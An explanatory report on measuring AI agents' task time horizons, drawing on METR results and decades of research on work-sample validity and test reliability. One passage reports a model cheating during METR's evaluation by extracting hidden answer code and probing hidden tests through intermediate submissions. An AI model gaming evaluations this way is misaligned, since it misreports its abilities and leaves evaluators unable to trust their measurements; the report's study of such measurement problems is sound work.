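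METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and most models have similar horizons with or without the public ones. Opus 4.6 was the exception, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Opus 4.5 passed between none and half of its runs on each of four RE-Bench tasks: fine-tuning GPT-2, the Rust contests, the scaling law and the damaged language model. Opus 4.6 passed 86% of its runs on the scaling law and every run on the other three.

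Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Barry suspects that the model is just very good at optimisation problems. If so, its scores are legitimate. However, a handful of these problems account for more than four hours of a widely quoted 12-hour horizon.

Most of these changes leave the horizon within METR's wide published interval. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any choice of analysis. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally either, but still concluded from it that a forecast published in January had been too cautious. That forecast put the most likely middle value for the end of 2026 at 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

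### Newer models and longer tasks

By the summer, cheating had also become a problem for the measurement. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other runs, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

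METR concluded that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Counting such a run as a success may overestimate the agent, but counting it as a failure may underestimate an agent that could have solved the problem honestly if it had needed to. METR has few results on long tasks, so a small number of these decisions can move the 50% point a long way.

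Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

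A working week is about 40 hours, at the top of the range that Cotra had thought likely for the end of the year. It also fits the earlier figures fairly well. METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in early March, and at one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 40 hours a little over six months later. However, the two numbers come from different sets of tasks, and timing people gets harder as tasks get longer. Timing four people on a week-long problem takes about 160 hours of skilled work, even if they all succeed.

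### Equal multiples, unequal gains

METR's graph has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Many readers take the two as equal amounts of progress, which they would be if every doubling of human time made a task harder for AI by the same amount, as METR assumes in its formula.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They kept most of the formula but replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve f:

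log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · f(log₂(t))

The curve, f, converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. It is the same for every model, and it can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, but it can never fall. If METR's assumption were exactly right, f would be a straight line.

The relationship between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for AI models was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks are barely harder for models than tasks of a few minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks half the time therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute tasks half the time, which raises its time horizon tenfold. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement.

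To check that they weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curve did better than the straight line on all twelve of their accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

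*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's earlier set of 170 tasks based on which models passed each one, without using the human times. A straight line between estimated difficulty and the logarithm of human time fit well, accounting for 81% of the variation. The paper also estimated that horizons double about every six months, close to METR's original figure.

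The two results are compatible, because a line can fit well from one second to 30 hours and still be wrong over a short stretch in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian also find that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well across METR's full suite, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score, the number a in the formula. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's axis, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's graph may therefore track the general ability of models on software tasks very well, even where the number of minutes on the axis is wrong.

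The 228 tasks stop at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the line should stay straight for longer ones. If difficulty levels off again beyond a day, horizons could jump from days to weeks after a modest improvement in the models. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while the models continue to improve. A rise in the horizon from 12 hours to 40 may therefore reflect a larger or smaller improvement than the earlier rise from 3.6 hours to 12, although the two look the same on the graph.

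## How well work samples predict job performance

A time horizon summarises an agent's results on test tasks, but it doesn't show whether those results predict performance at real work. Psychologists have studied that question in people for about a century. For many years they put the correlation between work sample scores and job performance at 0.54, higher than for any other way of choosing employees, but the best estimate is now 0.33.

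### Where 0.54 came from

The higher figure became well known through Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), which summarized 85 years of research on 19 hiring methods. It had already appeared in Hunter and Hunter's *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (1984), which based it on a 1974 review by Asher and Sciarrino.

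Asher and Sciarrino thought that the more closely a test matches the job point for point, the better it predicts performance, according to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991). Their review covered 60 correlations, half from "verbal" work samples and half from "motor" ones. The average correlation with job proficiency was 0.45 for the verbal tests and 0.62 for the motor tests. The categories were loose, however, and Hunter and Hunter remarked that the verbal tests differed little from tests of job knowledge, and that the motor tests came from jobs that involved tasks such as computer programming and map reading.

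Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, found more serious problems in the 1974 review. Some of its tests were not work samples, because applicants only answered questions about the job or said what they would do in a given situation. Some of its studies compared only the best and worst thirds of workers, which inflates a correlation because their performance varies more than that of a normal workforce. In others, the person who rated the employees' job performance had also given them the test or knew their scores. Roth and colleagues found six correlations with this fault, which averaged 0.69.

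Roth and colleagues' meta-analysis combined the results of 54 studies of about 10,500 people. It included only tests in which people carried out tasks from the job, and only studies in which the people who scored the test did not also rate job performance. The average correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for the unreliability of the performance measures.

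Studies published up to 1982 averaged 0.31 before correction, and later ones averaged 0.25. Cognitive ability tests show a similar pattern. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job* (2024) combines 153 samples from this century and reports 0.16, or 0.22 after correction, well below the older estimates. The declines may have occurred because jobs changed or because researchers became more careful. Either way, a figure from the 1970s is a poor guide to what an employer can expect now.

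### Correcting for an unreliable criterion

Most studies use supervisors' ratings as the criterion, and two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. This random disagreement weakens any correlation with the ratings, even if the test itself is excellent. Classical test theory gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = correlation with true performance × √(reliability of the criterion)

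To estimate the correlation with true performance, you divide the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability. Roth and colleagues took the reliability of supervisors' ratings to be 0.60:

0.26 / √0.60 = 0.26 / 0.775 ≈ 0.34

For objective measures, such as how much a worker produces, they used 0.80, which would give 0.29. Their studies included both kinds of measure, and the combined result was 0.33.

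The corrected correlation depends on the assumed reliability of supervisors' ratings. Many researchers use 0.52, which would raise an observed correlation of 0.26 to 0.36. Supervisors agree less about complex jobs. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues cited average reliabilities of 0.60 for simple jobs and 0.48 for complex ones in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). If research is like other complex work, a correlation of 0.26 with supervisors' ratings of researchers would correspond to about 0.38 with the researchers' true performance.

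This correction deals only with random disagreement among supervisors. If all the supervisors in a company overrate people who talk well in meetings, their agreement will make the ratings look reliable, and the bias will remain. An employer who compares test scores with actual ratings will see a correlation nearer to 0.26 than 0.33. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, doubts that corrected figures should be used for selection at all.

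### Correcting for range restriction

Suppose a company tests 200 applicants and hires the 100 with the highest scores. Only those 100 will have performance ratings, and their test scores cover a narrower range than those of the full group. The correlation between scores and ratings will therefore be lower than if the company had hired all 200. Psychologists call this range restriction.

They measure it by comparing the spread of scores in the two groups:

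U = standard deviation among applicants / standard deviation among employees

If a company hires the top half on the test, the standard deviation among those hired is 0.60 of what it was among the applicants, so U is 1.67. The standard correction for this situation is

corrected r = U·r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With r = 0.33 and U = 1.67, the corrected correlation for work samples is about 0.50, which would reverse most of the drop from the old estimate.

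However, the formula assumes that the company used the test to decide whom to hire. In 53 of the 54 studies that Roth and colleagues collected, researchers gave the work sample to people who already had the job and had been hired some other way, perhaps through an interview. Psychologists call these concurrent studies, as opposed to predictive studies, which test applicants and measure their performance later.

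Range restriction in a concurrent study is indirect. Hiring by interview narrows the spread of work sample scores only to the extent that interview and work sample results correlate. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if the correlation is 0.50 and the company hired the top 30% of interviewees, the spread falls by only about 10%. They agreed with Roth and colleagues' decision not to correct for range restriction. Under the heaviest average restriction that Sackett and colleagues considered plausible, the estimated correlation between work sample scores and job performance would be 0.36.

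Sackett and colleagues mainly criticized how psychologists had treated other hiring methods. In a typical meta-analysis, only the predictive studies report the spread of scores among applicants, so reviewers had calculated U from those few studies and applied it to all of them. In 2023, a follow-up paper by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the studies in meta-analyses were concurrent. Reviewers had therefore been making large corrections to studies that mostly needed small ones. For cognitive ability, Hunter had derived a correction in another way, which raised the estimate from 0.36 to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues rejected that correction as implausibly large, and their own estimate is 0.31.

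The estimate for work samples fell instead because Roth and colleagues replaced the old set of studies with a better one. Hunter and Hunter had not corrected the earlier estimate for range restriction, so there was no correction to undo.

Philip Roth nevertheless joined the critics of the 2022 paper. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argue that range restriction in concurrent studies can be severe. They think an employer's original hiring method could plausibly correlate with the new test as highly as 0.90, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. Under those two conditions, the spread of scores would fall by more than a third by the 2022 paper's own calculations, and its estimate of 0.33 would be a serious underestimate. Oh and colleagues also argue that the correction formula Sackett and colleagues used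 understates the problem.

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) adds that the amount of restriction depends on the kind of test. Employees' scores are typically about 70% as spread out as applicants' on cognitive ability tests, but more than 90% as spread out on personality tests. The paper also notes that an interview and a work sample may be designed to measure the same skills, in which case hiring by interview would narrow the spread of work sample scores considerably. When the spread of applicants' scores is unknown, it suggests using national figures for applicants, reduced by about 10%, instead of assuming no restriction. That is practical for published tests, but an employer who has built a work sample for one job is unlikely to have national figures for it.

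Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) reply in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists. They accept that the conditions Oh and colleagues describe can occur, but doubt that these are common enough to dominate a meta-analysis.

Schmitt and colleagues (1984) found roughly equal correlations in concurrent studies and in predictive studies where the employer had not used the test for hiring, but lower correlations in predictive studies where the employer had used it. Critics of the 2022 paper cite the roughly equal correlations as a sign that range restriction affects both designs about equally, but the lower correlations are what Sackett and colleagues would expect. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing* (2025) compared employees with applicants at two large financial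 institutions, where range restriction had not affected the applicant groups. The correlations did not differ significantly, and correcting the employees' results for range restriction would probably have overstated how well the test predicted performance. This supports Sackett and colleagues, although it comes from only two companies and one assessment tool.

The estimate of 0.33 for work samples is probably a little low, but raising it back to 0.54 would require conditions that are unlikely to be typical. The ranking of hiring methods is less certain. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call it flawed and misleading, since one method may look better than another only because range restriction affected its studies less. The small difference between 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for cognitive ability could easily disappear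 or reverse.

### What a correlation of 0.33 buys

Squaring 0.33 gives 0.11, so differences in work sample scores account for about 11% of the variance in job performance. That makes the test sound nearly useless, which it isn't. An easier way to think about it is to take someone who scored in the top half of applicants and ask how likely they are to be in the top half on the job as well. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, the chance is

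1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. With no correlation, the chance is 50%. With a correlation of 0.33 it is 61%, and with 0.54 it would be 68%.

The table applies the same formula to several methods that Sackett and colleagues reviewed. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by a set standard. A biodata questionnaire asks about an applicant's background and counts the answers that have been associated with success in the past.

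| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance of top-half performance for a top-half scorer (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Biodata questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

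A work sample is therefore a weak guide to how any one person will perform, but it can still be very useful to an employer who hires many people. If a company hires only the top 10% of scorers and the correlation between scores and job performance is 0.33, its hires should perform on average about 0.6 standard deviations better than random hires. With a correlation of 0.54, the gain would be about 0.95 standard deviations.

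These figures are averages, and the correlation varies from one workplace to another. For work samples, Sackett and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 0.09 and an 80% range that starts at 0.21. So in about nine workplaces out of ten, the correlation should be above 0.21, which corresponds to a chance of 57%. The range for structured interviews starts lower, at 0.18, despite their higher average, because their results vary about twice as much. An employer who cares more about avoiding a bad test than finding the best one might reasonably prefer the work sample.

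Employers rarely rely on one method, so it also matters how much a work sample adds to the others. Schmidt and Hunter estimated that a cognitive ability test and a work sample together would correlate at 0.63 with performance, compared with 0.51 for the ability test alone. Roth and colleagues put the gain at 0.06, half as much. Work sample scores in their studies correlated at 0.32 with general cognitive ability, and they thought the true figure was probably higher. A work sample therefore partly measures general cognitive ability, which an employer could measure more cheaply with a written test.

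### Current employees and future performance

Of the 54 studies, 53 tested people who already had the job, so these studies show that employees who do well on a work sample tend to be doing well at work at about the same time. Only one study tested applicants and then followed them into the job, so Roth and colleagues could not meaningfully compare the two groups.

Hunter and Hunter, who published the higher figure of 0.54, listed work samples among the methods for choosing people who would go on doing much the same work as before, for example when an employer promotes or certifies them. They left work samples out of their list for entry-level jobs, where people learn the work after being hired. Later authors who quoted 0.54 as a general fact about hiring often dropped that distinction.

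Current employees differ from applicants in ways that could raise or lower the correlation. Employees who have been in the job longer may do better on both the test and the ratings for that reason alone, which would not happen among applicants who are all new to the job. But employees have little to gain from a researcher's test and may not try as hard as applicants, which could make their scores less informative.

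Ideally, researchers would test applicants, wait several years and see whether the scores still predicted performance. Almost no studies have done this for work samples, but Hunter and Hunter describe long follow-ups of two other methods.

Biodata questionnaires, which ask about a person's background, can lose validity over time. In a 1967 review of questionnaires that researchers had followed up more than once, the average correlation with the outcome they were meant to predict fell from 0.66 to 0.52, then to 0.36 and finally to 0.07. Brown claimed in 1978 that a questionnaire developed in 1933 to choose insurance salespeople had escaped this decline. But its correlation fell from 0.22 in 1939 to 0.08 in 1970, which Hunter and Hunter regard as the same decay that other studies had found. Some of the apparent decline is probably a statistical artifact, because designers choose the questions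 that work best in their first sample, and some of those worked only by chance. Work samples should suffer less from this because their content comes from the job, though they could still lose validity if the job changed.

A closer comparison is the assessment centre, where managers do simulated management tasks while assessors watch. Klimoski and Strickland followed 140 managers for three years after such an assessment. The assessors' ratings correlated at 0.34 with the grade the managers had reached and at 0.37 with their supervisors' view of their potential, but at −0.02 with ratings of their actual performance. Supervisors' performance ratings from before the assessment correlated at 0.38 with those later performance ratings.

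Klimoski and Strickland suspected that assessors and senior managers shared a stereotype of what a good manager looks like. If so, the assessment predicted who would get promoted without predicting who would do the job well. The study was small, so chance could have moved its −0.02 correlation with performance by about 0.17 in either direction. An earlier review of 21 studies had found a much higher correlation with performance, 0.33. But the same review found a correlation of 0.63 with promotion or potential, so the gap between predicting promotion and predicting performance was not unique to these managers.

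### Research jobs and research output

Few of the jobs in this literature resemble research. Sackett and colleagues note that simpler jobs make up more of it, because employers have more people in those jobs to test. Roth and colleagues sorted jobs into five levels of complexity, from receptionists and other unskilled workers to scientists, and found no clear trend across the levels in how well work samples predicted performance. That is mildly encouraging for testing researchers this way, but it doesn't establish how well work samples predict researchers' performance, and the average of 0.33 can't be used as an estimate for them.

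How well a selection method seems to work can depend heavily on the outcome used to judge it, as in a study of pharmaceutical scientists that Hunter and Hunter describe. In 1967, Tucker, Cline and Schmitt developed two ways of scoring the same kind of biodata questionnaire, one to predict supervisors' ratings and the other to predict how long the scientists would stay. The correlations with these outcomes were 0.32 and 0.50, respectively. When they used each scoring method to predict the other outcome, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.09. An employer who judged the questionnaire by how long people stayed would have thought it excellent without learning who did good science.

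The best-known evidence on research output comes from university admissions. Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2001) conducted a meta-analysis, covering more than 80,000 graduate students, of the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which many American universities have used to select graduate students. After corrections for range restriction and unreliable outcome measures, GRE scores correlated with grades at about 0.3 to 0.4. The correlations with research output, such as publications, were only about 0.1 for the general tests of verbal and quantitative reasoning and about 0.2 for the tests in a student's own subject. By the formula above, students who score in the top half on a general test have about a 53% chance of being in the top half for research output, and those who score in the top half on a subject test have about a 56% chance.

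The GRE is a written examination, so these results do not show how well a sample of research work would predict research output. The subject tests are closer to what students will work on, and they predicted output better than the general tests, as the argument for samples over signs would suggest. Publication counts are also a crude measure, since they favor students who join productive laboratories and do not distinguish important papers from trivial ones. Even so, examinations predict who will earn good grades much better than they predict who will produce research.

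## How many tasks a reliable measurement needs

A score on one long task is a weak basis for predicting a person's job performance or research output, because another task might have given a very different score. Suppose an employer gives two engineers eight hours to make a program run faster on a graphics processor, and one does much better. With only one score for each, the employer can't tell whether the winner is the better engineer or has just spent the past year on similar programs. If the task had been to repair a corrupted database, the other engineer might have won.

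Psychologists call this a person-by-task interaction, meaning that the ranking of people changes with the task. The engineer who knows graphics processors would probably win again next week, so the interaction isn't random. But the National Research Council explains that it still counts as measurement error for anyone who wants to generalise from the tasks in a test to the rest of the job.

### The US military's hands-on tests

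Some of the clearest figures come from a study, ordered by the US Congress, of how well enlisted people did their jobs. In the Navy's part, two retired machinist's mates watched 26 serving ones carry out 11 tasks in a ship's engine room, such as reading gauges and operating equipment. Each task had 12 to 49 steps. The examiners marked each step correct or incorrect, and a person's score on a task was the share of steps done correctly.

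The analysts then used generalizability theory, a method that divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. The National Research Council gives these results:

| Source of variation | Variance (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Some people are better overall | 6.26 |
| Some tasks are harder for everyone | 9.70 |
| Different people do well on different tasks | 25.84 |
| Examiners mark differently | 0.03 |
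| Everything else | 1.46 |

The person-by-task interaction was about four times as large as the differences in overall skill. To get the reliability of one task for ranking people, you divide the variance in overall skill by the total variance that affects the ranking:

6.26 / (6.26 + 25.84 + 1.46) ≈ 0.19

The difficulty of the tasks drops out because everyone did the same ones, so a hard task lowers all the scores equally.

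The two examiners' total scores correlated at 0.99, so there was no point in adding a third. The National Research Council attributes this agreement to careful scoring criteria and the step-by-step format, and notes that people who grade essays usually disagree more. In a study Smith describes, pairs of observers rated how considerate students were in group discussions, and their ratings correlated at 0.54 in one discussion and 0.23 in the next. Measuring research ability with tasks that people grade by judgement may therefore require more graders as well as more tasks.

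### The Spearman-Brown formula

Averaging over several tasks helps because each person's lucky and unlucky tasks partly cancel out. If someone does n tasks, the variance due to overall skill stays the same, while the variance due to the particular tasks shrinks to 1/n of what it was. The reliability of the average is therefore

R(n) = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

where r is the reliability of one task. This is the Spearman-Brown formula. It assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work in question and that doing well on one by luck doesn't help with the next.

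If one task has a reliability of 0.25, eight such tasks together have a reliability of 8 × 0.25 / (1 + 7 × 0.25) = 2 / 2.75, or about 0.73. Twelve have a reliability of 3 / 3.75 = 0.80. The last column of the table shows how often the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people would be the more skilled, if scores and skill follow a normal distribution. It comes from the formula in the previous section, with the square root of the reliability as the correlation.

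| Number of tasks | Reliability | Chance that the higher scorer is more skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 77% |
| 8 | 0.73 | 83% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 24 | 0.89 | 89% |

The first few tasks improve reliability the most, and doubling the test from 12 tasks to 24 adds only four percentage points. Many examiners treat a reliability of 0.80 as the minimum, although the National Research Council calls anything above 0.70 acceptable.

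Low reliability also limits how well a test can predict job performance. Random error in test scores weakens the correlation, just as random error in supervisors' ratings does. If perfectly measured skill would correlate at 0.40 with performance, scores from one task with a reliability of 0.25 would correlate at only 0.40 × √0.25 = 0.20. Scores from eight such tasks would correlate at 0.34.

### School science experiments

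A reliability of 0.25 for one task is realistic, or even a little high. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) compared three sets of school tests with the Navy's test and a similar test for Marine riflemen, which included giving CPR and measuring distances on a map.

| Test | Reliability of one task | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Science investigations | 0.15 | 23 |
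| Mathematics problems | 0.21 | 15 |
| California's state science test | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 0.12 | 35 |

The science investigations are the most like research. Fifth- and sixth-grade students had to find out which of three paper towels held the most water, what kind of surroundings sow bugs prefer, and what was inside six closed boxes that they could connect to batteries and bulbs. Even among the six boxes, which all tested knowledge of simple circuits, different students did well on different boxes.

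Students followed prescribed steps in California's science tasks but chose their own in the investigations. Shavelson and colleagues suggest that this may be why performance in the investigations varied so much more from task to task, though the two groups of students also differed. If they are right, a reliable measurement would need more tasks when the tasks are open-ended research than when they are scripted.

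Some of this variation may depend more on the day than on the task. When 26 of the students did the paper towel and sow bug investigations in May and again in October, differences in overall skill accounted for only 4% of the variation in scores, partly because nearly all the students scored high. Another 32% came from students who did better on the same investigation both times, and 59% came from students who did better on one investigation in May and on the other in October.

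A later paper from the same group, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, credits Cronbach and colleagues with pointing out in 1997 that a test given only once can't separate these two kinds of variation. An employer who sets several tasks would therefore benefit from spreading them over more than one day.

### Reliability by hours of testing

Medical schools face the same problem when they examine future doctors, since a student who handles a heart patient well may be lost with a skin complaint. van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, collected estimates of how reliability grows with testing time:

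| Examination | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short written cases | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Full simulated cases, in writing | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Oral examination about patient cases | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Circuit of stations with simulated patients | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Oral examination after an observed visit with a real patient | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

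Each row comes from a single study, so van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against using the table to pick the best method. All the methods need a large sample of cases, and most need several hours to reach a reliability of 0.80.

The circuit of stations was meant to replace subjective oral examinations with an objective, standardised test. It was more reliable than the older methods, but van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argue that this was mainly because students saw many patients and examiners in a short time. An unstructured oral examination can be just as reliable if it covers as many cases. Burch, Norman and colleagues found in *Are specialist certification examinations a reliable measure of physician competence?* (2008) that giving more weight to the clinical part of an examination made the whole less reliable, and they recommended adding more patients.

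The eight hours in the last column are therefore spread over many cases. If a student spent all eight on one patient, the examiners would learn far less about how the student would treat the next one.

### One eight-hour task or eight one-hour tasks

Suppose an employer has eight hours with each applicant and a set of one-hour tasks, each with a reliability of 0.25. Eight of these tasks together would have a reliability of 0.73. A single eight-hour task should be more reliable than a single one-hour task, because the employer sees more of the applicant's work, but it would need a reliability of 0.73 to match the eight short ones. That seems unlikely, because an applicant who misreads the problem in the first hour may lose most of the day, and one who happens to know the subject has an advantage throughout.

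If the eight-hour task had a plausible reliability of 0.40, the employer would need six such tasks to reach 0.80. That would take 48 hours of testing, compared with 12 hours using one-hour tasks.

For example, 61 experts made 71 attempts at RE-Bench's seven eight-hour research engineering tasks, so at least 51 of them attempted only one task. We can learn a fair amount from their scores about how experts as a group do on these tasks, but very little about which expert is the best researcher.

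However, a serious drawback of short tasks is that they cannot test whether someone can recover from spending three hours on a wrong idea, or decide halfway through the day to abandon an approach. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn that breaking a complex skill into small pieces can trivialise it. Examiners once tested clinical reasoning by splitting each case into separate steps, and the results did not distinguish experts from less experienced doctors well. Examiners' overall impressions also reflected expertise better than detailed checklists did.

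An employer who adds more one-hour tasks would get more reliable scores, but those scores could still measure only how well people do one-hour tasks. Much of the difficulty of research lies in what happens over days and weeks, so a few long tasks might be worth including despite their lower reliability, especially alongside a larger number of short ones.

### Why reruns don't replace new tasks

Unlike a person, an AI agent can repeat a task a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts. Those runs give a precise estimate of how often the agent succeeds at that task, but they don't make up for a shortage of tasks, because they don't show how it would do on a different one.

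Repeated tests of people have the same limitation, even though people remember the first test. When Marines took the same infantry test twice, their scores correlated at about 0.90. When they took two versions with different tasks, the correlation was 0.78, or 0.70 if the test included live fire. Smith describes a similar result from a study of 60 undergraduates who assembled models from a construction set. Their performance on a 40-piece model correlated at 0.86 with their performance on the same model nine weeks later, but at 0.67 with their performance on an 80-piece model. Repeating a task makes scores look more consistent because people's particular strengths and weaknesses on that task repeat too.

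The problem is more serious if an agent nearly always gets the same result on a given task. Take METR's GPT-5 agent, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Assume that it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. Its overall success rate is then 50%. The variance between tasks in its chance of success is 1/6, and the average variance between runs on the same task is 1/12. With n tasks and k runs of each, the standard error of the measured success rate, which is its typical distance from the true rate, is

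√((1/6 + 1/(12k)) / n)

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 14.4 points |
| 12 | 6 | 72 | 12.3 points |
| 12 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 11.8 points |
| 72 | 1 | 72 | 5.9 points |

Running each of the 12 tasks six times instead of once takes six times as much computing but reduces the error by only about two points. Those 72 runs give about as precise a result as single runs on 17 different tasks. Reruns do show how consistent an agent is on a task, which matters to anyone relying on it, and they keep one unlucky run from deciding the result.

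Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's whole suite. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and their chances of success had matched those a standard fitted curve predicts from how long the task takes humans.

The 60% is high because most tasks are much too easy or too hard for any given model. Six independent runs with a 95% chance of success all come out the same way 74% of the time, compared with 3% for six runs with a 50% chance. The gap between 60% and 83% means that much of what looks like chance in the fitted curve is fixed by the task, or by how well the task suits a particular model. Nguyen and Fithian's own method allows for this by giving less weight to repeated runs.

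If a task is harder than its length suggests for every model, it lowers all their scores but doesn't change their ranking. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) accordingly notes that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller errors than the horizons themselves. A task that happens to suit one model can change the ranking too, just as a task familiar to one person can change how people rank.

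Measuring a level of ability, such as whether an agent can do eight-hour tasks, takes more tasks than ranking people or models. The Navy's 11 tasks had a reliability of 0.72 for ranking machinist's mates but 0.65 for measuring how well each could do the job, because the second figure also depends on whether the test happened to contain hard tasks. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take 18 tasks for ranking and about 24 for measuring the level.

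METR probably needs even more tasks because it scores each one pass or fail. Some members of the National Research Council's committee had expected 10 to 15 tasks to be far too few, and were surprised at how reliable the military tests were. The committee attributed this reliability to scoring each task by the proportion of its many steps done correctly. It thought 10 to 15 tasks would probably have been far too few if each had been scored pass or fail.

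### What 79 task families are worth

METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, each with one to 20 similar tasks. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR in effect has fewer than 228 independent tasks. The effective number is somewhere between 79, which it would be if the tasks in each family were interchangeable, and 228, which it would be if they had nothing in common.

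For a success rate near 50%, the standard error could be as large as 5.6 percentage points with 79 independent results and 3.3 points with 228. Treating all 1,368 runs, six per task, as independent would give 1.4 points and greatly overstate the precision. Nguyen and Fithian therefore use the family as the unit when they calculate confidence intervals.

Even 79 overstates how many tasks help measure any one model's time horizon, because results on tasks far from the horizon provide little information about where it is. A strong model passes nearly all of the 66 single-step tasks, so they are almost no help in determining whether its horizon is eight hours or 16. shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that METR's older suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons fell that year.

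Adding tasks helps reduce the uncertainty. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times, according to METR's comparison of the two suites. But according to Barry's research note for METR, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is still often a factor of two in either direction.

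Very long tasks are scarce mainly because they are expensive to make and to time. Evaluators can't build one by stringing short tasks together, and to time one they need people who can finish it. Timing four people on each of a dozen 40-hour tasks would take about a year of full-time work for one person. METR has mostly estimated how long such tasks take instead.

Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, and describe the models' capabilities as "getting harder to measure". A discussion on the forum LessWrong of *You're gonna need a bigger boat* mentions cheaper approaches, such as training AI judges to estimate how long a task would take a person, or using records of ordinary work. Many of the resulting measures would not be in human hours. METR might then be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive without knowing whether the AI's time horizon is more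 than 200 hours.

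## Whether an agent's score carries over to real work

Testing an agent on more tasks makes its score more reliable, but only evidence from real work can show what the score predicts. For people, hiring studies have found a correlation of about 0.33 between work sample scores and job performance. There is no established equivalent for AI agents. The closest evidence comes from programmers' reviews of agents' code, trials of developers working with and without AI, and AI companies' own records.

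### What a validity coefficient would need

Psychologists measure how well applicants' test scores predict their performance on the job. To do the same for agents, researchers would need to score many of them on a benchmark, put them all to work on the same kind of job, and ask people who didn't know the scores to judge the results.

Companies release only a few leading models a year, which is one obstacle to testing whether benchmark scores predict job performance. If a benchmark correlated at 0.90 with job performance across five models, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from 0.09 to 0.99. With 50 models, it would run from 0.83 to 0.94.

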